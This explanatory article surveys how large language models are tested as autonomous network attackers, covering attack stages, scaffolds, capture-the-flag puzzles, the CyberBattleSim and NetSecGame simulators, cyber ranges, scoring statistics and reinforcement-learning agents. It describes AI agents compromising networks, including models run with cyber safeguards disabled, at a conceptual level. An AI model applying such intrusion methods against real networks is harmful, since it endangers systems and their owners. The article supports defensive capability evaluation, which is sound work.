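# How well large language models perform as autonomous attackers in simulated computer networks

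## What does it mean to test a language model as a network attacker?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2023 researchers have connected language models to hacking tools, put them inside isolated computer networks and recorded how far their attacks get without human help. They do this mainly to help defenders. An organisation that knows what a model can do to a certain kind of network has some idea whether its own is at risk.

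Testing language models as network attackers grew out of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, trace the practice to the "tiger teams" that government and industry formed in the 1960s. Automatic scanning tools arrived in the 1990s, but skilled people still do most of the rest, and a professional may spend around 80 hours on a single engagement. They have to read long, untidy output, work out what it implies and change course when a route is closed. Earlier attempts to automate that part treated an attack as a path through a graph or as a formal decision problem. They typically needed extensive knowledge of the target beforehand, and they produced fixed plans that worked poorly when something unexpected happened.

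### Networks and intrusions

A network is a group of computers that can exchange data, and each computer in it is a host. Administrators usually split a larger network into subnets, which are blocks of hosts with neighbouring addresses, to separate, for example, the accounts department's machines from those that run the public website. A service is a program on a host that waits for requests from other machines and answers them, such as a web server, a database or a remote-login program. A firewall enforces rules about which hosts may reach which services. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as a programming error, a guessable password or a careless setting. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw.

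Attackers usually have to go through other machines to reach the one that holds the valuable data. They begin with reconnaissance, finding out which hosts exist and which services run on them. They then use a weakness in one of those services to gain a foothold, their first point of access inside the network. The foothold is often an ordinary account with few rights, so they may next try to gain an administrator's powers, which is called privilege escalation. They repeat their reconnaissance from inside, where they can see more of the network, and move from the first compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. A common last step is exfiltration, copying data out to a place the attacker controls, though some attackers want to destroy data or hold it to ransom. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) illustrates an attacker moving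 from one infected desktop computer to a second, then to a third using a stored password, then to a web server, and finally into a database using leaked login details.

Security staff use standard lists of these stages. The best-known, the Cyber Kill Chain of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, and its practical lesson is that blocking any one of them stops the attack. Al-Sinani and Mitchell also report the standard criticism that real intrusions skip stages or take them in another order. Many defenders therefore pair it with ATT&CK, a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, which sorts attackers' behaviour into fourteen tactics and does not assume a fixed order. For the same reason, a test that awards points stage by stage can give the wrong score to an attacker that takes a route the test's designers did not plan for.

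Many of the tests start partway through the attack sequence. Microsoft's example begins with one machine already infected. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the same choice at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's test networks at that time assumed that the attacker had already gained access. A high score on such a test is evidence about a model's ability to spread through a network, but hardly any evidence about its ability to gain access in the first place, for example through a deceptive email or stolen password.

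### Agents, scaffolds and autonomy

A language model only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and supplies instructions and memory. The model and scaffold together form an agent, a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Some researchers define "agent" more narrowly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey that also experimentally compares 13 open-source attack systems, uses the word only for a language model with an assigned role, its own working memory and the authority to make decisions, so one system may contain several agents. The broader sense is more useful for comparing language models with attackers that contain no language model.

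Most of the scaffolds in that survey divide the work into planning, execution and summarising. A planner tracks the attack as a whole and picks the next objective, and an executor turns that objective into commands. A summariser shortens the output, because a single scan can return hundreds of lines and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Each hand-over can lose a detail that matters later. If the steps must follow a fixed order, an early error may also go uncorrected and spoil the steps after it. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in a different one.

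Autonomy depends on who makes the decisions during the attack. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) describes two setups built around the same model. In the first, a person writes the prompts, keeps track of the network and the actions so far, and asks the model what to do next. In the second, a control program fills in the prompts, runs the commands and returns the output, and the model decides when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and then to exfiltration. The model is an autonomous attacker only in the second setup. In the first it is an adviser, and its success depends heavily on the person taking the advice.

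Ghanem describes partly autonomous sessions in which a person watches an agent work and gives it hints between steps. These sessions give AISI a qualitative sense of how close a model is to solving a task, which is useful when the model is failing, but not a success rate. Even a run without hints involves human decisions, since someone has chosen the goal, the starting machine, the tools and how much the instructions explain.

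### Puzzles, simulators and ranges

The simplest kind of test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, which security specialists also play in competitions. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the player has to exploit the vulnerability to read it. Grading is easy because a program only has to check whether the player's answer matches the string. AISI has a collection of these puzzles at several levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

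That is good evidence of a fast-growing skill, but the puzzles leave out much of what an intruder does. Ghanem, who had commissioned and adapted many of them, complains that they tend to run only on Linux servers, on a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false leads and no one monitoring. Players also publish their solutions online, so a model's training data may include the answers, and the result is all-or-nothing unless the designers add checkpoints or read the logs. Ghanem concedes that designers could fix each of these defects separately, but AISI preferred to build something new.

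At the other extreme, an abstract simulator uses no real machines. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, released in April 2021, represents a network as a graph of nodes with weaknesses planted in them. The attacker starts with one node and sees only part of the graph. It can run a local attack on a node it owns, attack another node remotely, or connect to another node. Each weakness has conditions under which it works, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. Taking over a node earns a reward equal to the node's value. No attack code runs, so the simulator is safe to publish and can quickly be run thousands of times.

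An abstract simulator such as CyberBattleSim can test planning on its own. In one small CyberBattleSim network, the best possible attacker needs about 20 actions to take over every machine, a person on a first attempt needs about 50, and an agent that chose at random took about 500 in the run that Microsoft showed. Some learning algorithms reached the human level through repeated play, while others were still doing poorly after 50 attempts. But on a network that never changes, memory helps an agent as much as understanding does, as Microsoft pointed out, so its researchers also trained an agent on a four-node network and tested it on a similar ten-node one, where it did very well. No run in CyberBattleSim can show whether the attacker could write a working command or make sense of a real tool's output. The same limit applies to other abstract simulators, including NetSecGame, in which researchers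 have set language models against trained agents.

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual computers running real software. The attacker has to find the computers, break into them and move between them with actual tools. One example is AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI also calls this a simulation, but the software is real and only the company is imaginary. Ghanem says a good range should have several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, false leads, and clues on one machine that help with another. It should also check whether the attack had effects in the network, such as data leaving it, and not just whether the attacker found a hidden string.

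Ranges are expensive to build well, and Ghanem suspects that the people with the right skills are mostly busy defending real systems. Software can generate many ranges, but it is hard to make each one as coherent as a real network, where a document on one host might describe the layout of another. AISI warned in its April 2026 evaluation that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Success there showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but not how it would do in a well-defended one.

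### The first attackers

CyberBattleSim came out of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that play video games better than people, and Microsoft's researchers proposed to treat a computer network as another game. They soon found that a network offers a vast number of moves at a time, compared with a handful in a video game. Their basic agents also had no internal memory to store a password for later use.

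Language models, by contrast, started with a good deal of knowledge about hacking tools but no practice at the game. One of the earliest experiments, by Moskal and colleagues in October 2023, used GPT-3.5, which could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, including both prompt and answer. The target was a single machine that its makers had deliberately filled with well-known vulnerabilities. The agent scanned the machine, picked a suitable weakness, gained full control and packed sensitive files into an archive, but the archive never reached the attacker's computer. The run ended anyway because the system relied on the model to judge when the campaign was over, which is a good reason for later tests to check outcomes independently.

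A second experiment exposed ten services one at a time, with ten attempts at each. The model's suggestions gained access every time on two services, six to nine times on four, and never on the other four, one of which had no vulnerability. Moskal and colleagues were astonished that the chain of steps worked at all, but wondered whether it worked because of the model or because the target was so easy.

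*AUTOATTACKER* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 14 tasks on Windows and Linux virtual machines, ranging from writing a file to a mock ransomware attack. GPT-4 completed all 14, succeeding in at least two of three attempts at each. (The text reports a perfect success rate at the least random setting, but the results list two out of three for one task.) GPT-3.5 completed three tasks, and two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 completed none. The weaker models mostly failed by writing commands that were wrong for the situation or in the wrong format. CyberBattleSim can't test for these errors because its players choose actions from a menu instead of writing commands.

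Xu and colleagues switched off the anti-virus software and varied how much help the agent received. On the ransomware task, GPT-4 with a brief statement of the goal succeeded in all three attempts when it could consult a store of earlier successful actions, and failed in all three without the store. When it was given a detailed description of the goal instead, it again succeeded in all three, but needed about twice as many exchanges with the model. No human intervened in any of these runs, but the result depended on how much guidance was built in beforehand.

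By August 2024, the strongest open-weight models had caught up with a leading proprietary model on simple attacks. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) found that they performed about equally well against known vulnerabilities on practice machines. All these results are now out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke through a better-secured network that had no deliberately planted attack route.

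The early work left two comparisons to pursue. One is between prompted language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning on the network they attack. The trained agent has practice on that network that the prompted model lacks, but it doesn't have the model's general knowledge, so it is not obvious which should win or which would cope better if the network changed. The two categories have also begun to overlap. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 81 papers, describes a progression from text-only prototypes to language models that have themselves been trained with reinforcement learning.

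The other comparison is between older and newer language models. In AutoAttacker, a small early example, GPT-3.5 completed three tasks and GPT-4 completed fourteen. The scaffold and the machines stayed the same, so most of the difference must come from the model. Results from separate papers are much harder to compare this way because each paper uses its own scaffold and network.

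## How are simulated attacks set up and scored?

A score on a simulated attack depends on the simulator's rules about what the attacker can see and do, when an attempt ends, and what counts as success. NetSecGame, an abstract simulator, has few enough rules to describe in full. *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a later version with slightly different rewards.

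### The rules of NetSecGame

The 2026 experiments use a small company network with five office computers in one subnet and five servers in another. The attacker's own server on the internet is the 11th host. Each episode, or complete attempt, starts with the attacker in control of one randomly chosen office computer. The attacker has to find the server that holds the target data, take control of that server and copy the data to its own server. The episode ends when the attacker succeeds or has made 100 moves.

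At each step, the attacker has six lists instead of a map of the network: the networks it knows of, the hosts it knows of, the hosts it controls, the services it has found, the data it has found, and the connections it knows to be blocked. After every move, the game returns the lists with anything new added. The attacker normally has to work out which moves are legal from what it knows, because the game does not list them. Rigaki and colleagues chose this design because it is closer to a real intruder's position. However, one trained agent in the 2026 experiments was given the full list of moves at the start, because its neural network needed one output for every possible move.

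There are five types of action. Each needs some details filled in, such as which host to start from and which to aim at.

| Action | What the attacker learns or gains | What it has to choose | Possible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNetwork | Which hosts are in a network | A starting host and a network | 11 × 4 = 44 |
| FindServices | Which services a host runs | A starting host and a target host | 11 × 11 = 121 |
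| ExploitService | Control of a host | A starting host and a service on the target | 11 × 13 = 143 |
| FindData | Which data a host holds | A starting host and a target host | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| ExfiltrateData | A copy of the data on another host | A source, a destination and a data item | 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 |

To exploit a service, the attacker only has to name it, and the game determines whether the attack works. In the 2024 version, whoever sets up the game can give each type of action its own probability of success.

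A firewall between the two subnets blocks everything that its rules do not allow. The office computers may connect to three of the five servers: a file server, a database and a web server. No server may open a connection to an office computer. Traffic within a subnet is unrestricted, so an attacker can reach the other two servers, but only after taking over one of the three exposed ones. Both subnets may connect to the internet, which the attacker needs to get the data out.

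### How large the game is

Lukáš and colleagues estimate the number of different situations, or states, that the game can be in. They treat each of the 11 hosts as unknown, known or controlled, which gives 3¹¹ combinations. They then add 42 yes-or-no facts: whether the attacker has discovered each of 13 services, 5 data items and 4 networks, and whether the firewall blocks each of 20 pairs of hosts. The total is

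3¹¹ × 2¹³⁺⁵⁺⁴⁺²⁰ = 177,147 × 4.4 × 10¹² ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁷.

This count is too high because it includes states that cannot arise, such as the attacker knowing about a file on a host it has not discovered. The 20 firewall pairs alone multiply the total by about a million, but even without them about 7 × 10¹¹ states would remain.

The number of possible actions is the sum of the last column in the table. With N hosts, M networks, S services and D data items, it is

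NM + 2N² + NS + N²D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1,034.

More than half of these actions copy data, and some are pointless, such as copying a file from a host to itself. Far fewer actions are legal at any one moment. Lukáš and colleagues assume between 10 and 100, which gives roughly 10¹⁹ combinations of a state and a legal action. Trying each once, at a million per second, would take about 300,000 years. An agent that learns by playing therefore can't memorise the right move for every state and has to treat new situations like similar ones it has already met.

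### Rewards

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards and penalties. In both versions of NetSecGame, the attacker loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, with nothing for partial progress. In the 2026 experiments, a language-model attacker averaged 27.8 moves in the episodes it won, for an average return of 72.2. Eight human experts who played a smaller network for the 2024 paper averaged 17.68 moves and a return of 82.32. The highest possible return in 2026 was 95, for a win in five moves, presumably one of each type.

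The two versions penalize failure differently. Some of the 2024 experiments included a simple automatic defender. If it detected the attacker, the episode ended in failure with a 50-point penalty. With one point also deducted per move, detection on move 20 would give a score of −70. Rigaki and colleagues list no extra penalty for running out of moves. With a limit of 100 moves, an attacker that was never going to succeed would therefore have scored better by getting caught early than by playing to the end.

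The 2026 experiments had no defender, although their settings include a 5-point penalty for a "false positive" that seems to be meant for defenders. They also include a 10-point penalty for failure. Lukáš and colleagues describe this as a penalty for failed actions, but their results suggest that the game deducts it once, at the end of a lost episode. The language-model attacker reached the step limit in only one episode and scored −110, which is one point lost for each of 100 moves plus a single 10-point penalty.

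An attacker can win often and still have a poor average return. For example, an attacker that won half its episodes in 28 moves and ran out of moves in the other half would average (72 − 110) / 2 = −19. Returns are comparable only when they are calculated with the same rewards. One trained agent in the 2026 experiments learned from a modified scheme that gave 1,000 points for success. The published comparison lists its average return as 62, close to the language model's 64, but it won 66% of its episodes and took 67 moves on average, so its return under the game's own rewards should have been about −5.

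The win rate, the share of episodes in which the attacker reaches its goal, avoids this problem but still depends on how many moves the attacker is allowed. In one 2024 scenario, the same GPT-4 attacker won 80% of its episodes with a limit of 30 moves and all of them with a limit of 60.

### How CyberBattleSim differs

In CyberBattleSim, the attacker tries to take over machines rather than steal a particular file. The reward for an action depends on its type, its result and the machine's value (*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, 2023). An optional, non-learning defender can evict the attacker by wiping and reinstalling machines. Rigaki and colleagues object to environments in which the attacker wins by controlling more than half the network, because real attackers don't usually aim for that.

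In CyberBattleSim's "chain" scenario, the attacker works its way through ten machines to reach the last. It earns points for each machine it takes over and each set of login details it finds. These intermediate rewards help a learning agent, which would otherwise get no reward until its first win, but they also let an agent collect points for unnecessary moves. The shortest solution takes 22 moves and earns 6,154 points. A trained agent and a GPT-4 attacker both won every time. The trained agent averaged 22.3 moves and almost exactly that score, while the GPT-4 attacker averaged 31 moves but scored slightly higher, at 6,161. A slower attacker could not score higher in NetSecGame, which deducts a point for each unnecessary move.

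Rigaki and colleagues also found that CyberBattleSim's rewards depended on which interface they used. The interactive mode deducted points for repeated attacks, failed exploits and invalid actions, but the standard interface for training agents did not. The researchers kept these penalties for all their attackers. Anyone comparing returns from different CyberBattleSim papers would need to know whether each paper applied the penalties.

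The two simulators also give the attacker different information. According to Lukáš and colleagues, CyberBattleSim has a similarly large number of underlying configurations, but learning agents usually receive a summary in the form of a fixed list of perhaps a few dozen numbers. The summary often includes facts about the whole network that a NetSecGame attacker would have to discover for itself. Rigaki and colleagues write that other simulators typically give the agent the complete set of valid actions. So an agent that does well in CyberBattleSim may have solved an easier problem than one that does equally well in NetSecGame, even if the networks are about the same size.

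### Scoring a cyber range

A cyber range runs real software with no built-in scoring, and the attacker can enter any command. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as progress and how to detect it.

The strictest measure is full completion. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22, but its attempts were uneven. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is not far above the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the range.

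Steps may also differ in difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and measures progress by milestone, so that a series of many small steps doesn't dominate the score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) counts the hosts on which the attacker gains the highest level of privilege. This count doesn't depend on the attacker following a planned route, but it gives the same credit for an unimportant machine as for the company's main database.

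Evaluators also need evidence that an attack succeeded, because an agent can be wrong about its own success, as Moskal and colleagues found. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built a checker that looks for a marker file on each host the agent was supposed to take over. If the task requires an administrator's powers, the marker must be in a folder reserved for the administrator. In separate tests on web applications, an agent that claims to have broken into a database must produce a random string stored there.

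The checker for web applications also compares the vulnerability the agent used with a list of known ones, and gives no credit for an unlisted vulnerability, even one of the same kind. This keeps scores consistent between agents but can understate what they did. Some agents found real vulnerabilities that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

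### Attempts, time and cost

A language model's results vary from run to run, so most evaluators give each model several attempts. Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at each task. In an average attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks, and it solved 43.9% of them at least once in the three attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 68% at least once. The agent must have failed on many of the same tasks each time, so it would gain less from further attempts than you would expect from its average.

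The best of three attempts is the more informative score when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but the average is more relevant against a watchful defender, who might stop the attack after the first failure.

Liu and colleagues excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue on safety grounds. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model's ability, but a criminal using the same model would have run into those refusals too.

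Each test also limits how long the model can work. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours for each network task. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The scaffold periodically condenses the record of the attempt so that the model can keep working. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a higher one.

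AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. For three older models, the line averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. The band tends to widen with more runs, so a wider band doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more erratic.

Limits on tokens, time and money affect models differently. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens and 85 minutes per network task, while GLM-5.1 used about 18 million tokens but took 111 minutes. The limit was 120 minutes, so slower models probably ran out of time in some attempts, and their scores may partly reflect how quickly the provider's computers responded.

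The differences in price are much larger. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, by AISI's figures, one run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek.

Evaluators can also report how long a successful attack took. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A set-up error gave the model a head start, so the attack might have taken longer on the network as AISI designed it.

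### How much a few runs can settle

Many published results are based on about ten attempts because ranges are slow and expensive to run. Three successes in ten suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a very different true rate could easily have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are plausible. One standard method, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, excludes any true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

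A perfect record also leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds with probability p succeeds 12 times in a row with probability p¹². If p is 90%, that happens 28% of the time, so a model that fails one attempt in ten could quite easily have a perfect record over 12 runs. If p is 74%, it happens slightly less than 3% of the time, which is close to the cut-off, so the interval for 12 successes in 12 runs goes from about 74% to 100%.

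EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. With so few runs, the decision to exclude one can matter a good deal. The lower end of GPT-6 Astra's confidence interval is about 72% if the twelfth run is excluded and about 62% if it counts as a failure.

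Comparing two models is harder still. In a later round of tests, the AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. The interval for 6 in 10 extends from 26% to 88%, and most of it overlaps with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two models were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes would appear about 37% of the time. A small number of attempts can still reveal very large differences, such as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in every attempt.

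The interval depends somewhat on the method used to calculate it. The formula in most introductory textbooks assumes that results follow a bell curve, and for 12 successes in 12 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for fewer than a few hundred data points. It also finds that the Clopper-Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary, and recommends either a method published by Wilson in 1927 or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated and real evaluations, and Wilson's was one of the two best for pass-or-fail results. Wilson's method gives 11% to 60% for 3 in 10 and a lower limit of 76% for 12 in 12. These intervals are slightly narrower than the Clopper-Pearson ones, but not enough to change the conclusions.

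Simulated episodes are short, so researchers can run many of them and estimate an attacker's win rate more precisely. The language-model attacker in the 2026 NetSecGame experiments won 250 of 263 episodes, which gives a confidence interval of about 92% to 97% for its win rate on that network. But the interval only accounts for chance variation between runs of the same test. It does not account for a set-up error that helps the attacker every time, and it does not apply to other networks, however many runs the model completes on this one.

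## How do prompted language models and reinforcement-learning agents choose their moves?

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy through practice, while a prompted language model chooses actions using its general knowledge and the information its scaffold provides.

Suppose an attacker in NetSecGame controls an office computer, A, and has just scanned the network and found a second computer, B. It doesn't yet know which services B runs. It could look for services on B, search A for data, or scan the same network again, though the real game would usually offer more moves. Most people would look for services on B, because the attacker must find one to exploit before it can attack B, and scanning again would reveal nothing new.

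### Prompting a language model

The main language-model attackers in NetSecGame use reasoning-and-acting prompting, or ReAct. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a model write "thoughts" as well as actions. A thought has no effect on the environment, but the model reads it before its next step. It might divide a goal into parts, keep track of progress or revise a plan that isn't working. Yao and colleagues showed the model one or two solved examples without changing its parameters. Its success rate exceeded that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text game about household tasks and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site.

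In those two tasks, the model chose when to write a thought. For NetSecGame, Rigaki and colleagues replaced this choice with a fixed routine that calls the model twice for every move. The first call gives the model the rules of the game and a description of the current state, and asks it to list the objects in the state and what it could do with them. In our example, a good answer would note that the attacker controls A and that B has no known services.

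In the second call, the model receives the rules and the state again, its own assessment, an example of each type of action and a list of its recent actions. It has to reply with one action in JSON, a standard format that programs can read. Here the best reply would be FindServices, with A as the starting host and B as the target. If the action is valid, the scaffold sends it to the game, which returns the new state, and the routine repeats.

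The scaffold also records whether each action was valid and whether it was useful. "Useful" only means that the state changed. Finding a service on B would count as useful, but repeating the scan would not.

In the 2026 experiments by Lukáš and colleagues, this memory held the last ten actions, while the attacker's winning episodes averaged about 28 moves. The model's discoveries remain available after ten moves because they stay in the description of the state. But a search that found no data isn't recorded there, so the model may repeat it once the memory drops it.

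The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, never change during these attacks, and the scaffold carries nothing over from one episode to the next. An attacker that has won 200 episodes therefore has no advantage over one playing its first. Lukáš and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so other researchers can run the same model. Rigaki and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and complained that changes to commercial models made their results hard to reproduce.

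It is unclear how much the reasoning itself helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on tasks including the same household game, and concluded that ReAct's success came from how closely the solved examples resembled the task, not from alternating reasoning with action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. The resemblance explanation doesn't fit NetSecGame very well, because its examples show single actions, not complete attacks.

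Rigaki and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the model everything in a single prompt, without the separate assessment. On a small network, GPT-4 won every completed episode with either design, and judging by the average returns, the assessment saved only about five moves per episode. It mattered more for GPT-3.5, which never won with the single prompt but won a third of its episodes with the two-call routine. So the assessment may mostly compensate for a weaker model.

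Repetition is a known weakness of ReAct. Yao and colleagues found that their model sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and GPT-3.5 had a similar problem in NetSecGame. Rigaki and colleagues tried making the single-prompt model's output more random whenever it repeated itself. This helped GPT-3.5 but made GPT-4 much worse.

The model can also propose actions that the game doesn't allow. Lukáš and colleagues write that their ReAct attacker could select only from the currently valid actions, yet they attribute 12 of its 13 losses to reaching the limit on invalid actions. Presumably the scaffold rejected invalid actions after the model proposed them, which helps the model less than a menu of only valid actions would.

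### Learning a value for each move

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods. The agent needs no knowledge of how networks work. It keeps a table with a number for every combination of a state and an action. The number, called a Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each move, the agent updates one entry. In slightly simplified notation, the formula from Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, is

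Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

where

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took;
- r is the immediate reward;
- s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest value in the table for any action b in that state;
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence;
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

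The part in square brackets is the target, a fresh estimate of what the action was worth.

Suppose that, partway through training, the table gives 41 for scanning again, 40 for looking for services on B and 30 for searching A. An agent that always took the action with the highest value would scan again and might never discover its mistake. Agents in training therefore usually pick a random action some of the time. Say the agent happens to look for services on B. The move costs one point and reveals a service, and the best action in the new state is to exploit that service, with a value of 60. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new value for looking for services is

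0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 60) = 36 + 5.3 = 41.3.

This is the highest of the three values, so the agent will tend to look for services the next time it is in this state. If it scans again, it will lose one point and stay in the same state, and the value of scanning will fall to 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 41.3) ≈ 40.5. The agent can thus learn that repeated scans are wasteful without being given a rule against them.

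The agent learns the value of 60 for exploiting the service from earlier wins. If every value starts at zero, the first win raises the value of the final move to only 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. The move before it then has a value of −0.1, because the agent lost a point for making it and reached a state whose value was still zero. The next time the agent makes that move, its value rises to about 0.7. Information about the goal spreads backwards through the table, usually one move at a time, so a long attack takes many episodes to learn. Rigaki and colleagues trained their Q-learning agent for 50,000 episodes.

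Watkins and Dayan proved that the values will eventually become correct if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the learning rate at a suitable pace. That guarantee is of little use in a game as large as NetSecGame. The table also treats each state as unrelated to the others, so if the state includes addresses and B's address changes, the agent is in a state it has never seen and can't apply what it learned about the old one.

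### Replacing the table with a neural network

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and calculates a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its output moves towards the target. This also changes its output for similar states, so the agent can make a reasonable guess in a situation it hasn't met before.

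van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe two other important parts of DQN. One is a replay memory, which stores past moves so that the agent can learn from random samples of them, not just from its latest move. The other is a target network, an older copy of the main network that the agent uses to calculate targets. The agent updates this copy only occasionally. Without it, every adjustment to the network would also shift the target that the network is trying to match.

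DQN still tends to overestimate values, because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose three actions are all really worth 50, but the network estimates them at 45, 50 and 55. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is 5 too high, and this error raises the estimated values of earlier moves. The overestimate grows with the number of actions. If m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.82 for 10 actions and 0.98 for 100.

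Double DQN, or DDQN, uses the main network to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from the target network. Suppose the attacker has found a service on B, and the main network gives exploiting it the highest value. The target network gives 52 for exploiting the service and 58 for another scan. DQN would use the 58, for a target of −1 + 0.9 × 58 = 51.2, while DDQN would use the 52, for a target of 45.8. An inflated value from the target network now affects the target only if the main network also ranks that action highest. But the target network is an older copy of the main one, so they can share errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes DDQN as only a partial remedy.

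Standard DQN already has a separate target network, although Lukáš and colleagues describe this network as DDQN's addition to DQN. Their two agents differ much more in the information they receive than in how they calculate targets.

Their DQN agent describes each valid move with 12 numbers, none of which is an address. Three concern the machine the move starts from, six concern the target, and three concern the known network as a whole. For the search for services on B, the numbers would encode, among other things, that the attacker doesn't control B, has found no services on it and knows of no firewall rule blocking the way. For each move, the neural network calculates five values, one for each type of action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value overall. One version of the agent also keeps a second replay memory for moves that made progress, so that it can train on these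 rare successes more often.

The DDQN agent receives the complete state as text, including the addresses. A pretrained language model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts the text into a long list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. The agent's own neural network then calculates a value for every action in the game. The agent gets the full list of actions at the start and a list of the currently valid ones at each step.

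Lukáš and colleagues also changed the DDQN agent's rewards. They added 50 points if a move changed the state, subtracted 50 if it didn't, and divided the total by 10. Finding a service on B earns (−1 + 50)/10 = 4.9 points, while repeating the scan earns −5.1. Like CyberBattleSim's intermediate rewards, these rewards give the agent feedback before its first win. But the winning move earns only (99 + 50)/10 = 14.9 points, about the same as three ordinary discoveries, so the rewards push the agent less strongly toward the goal.

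### Using roles instead of addresses

Conceptual Q-learning goes back to a table but identifies machines by what the attacker knows about them instead of by address. Before the agent sees the state, a translation program replaces each address with a label showing whether the machine is inside the company's network, whether the attacker controls it and which services it runs. In our example, A becomes a controlled internal host and B an unknown internal host. The program labels each network by the number of hosts the attacker has found in it. If the company changes all its addresses, the labels and the values the agent has learned for them stay the same.

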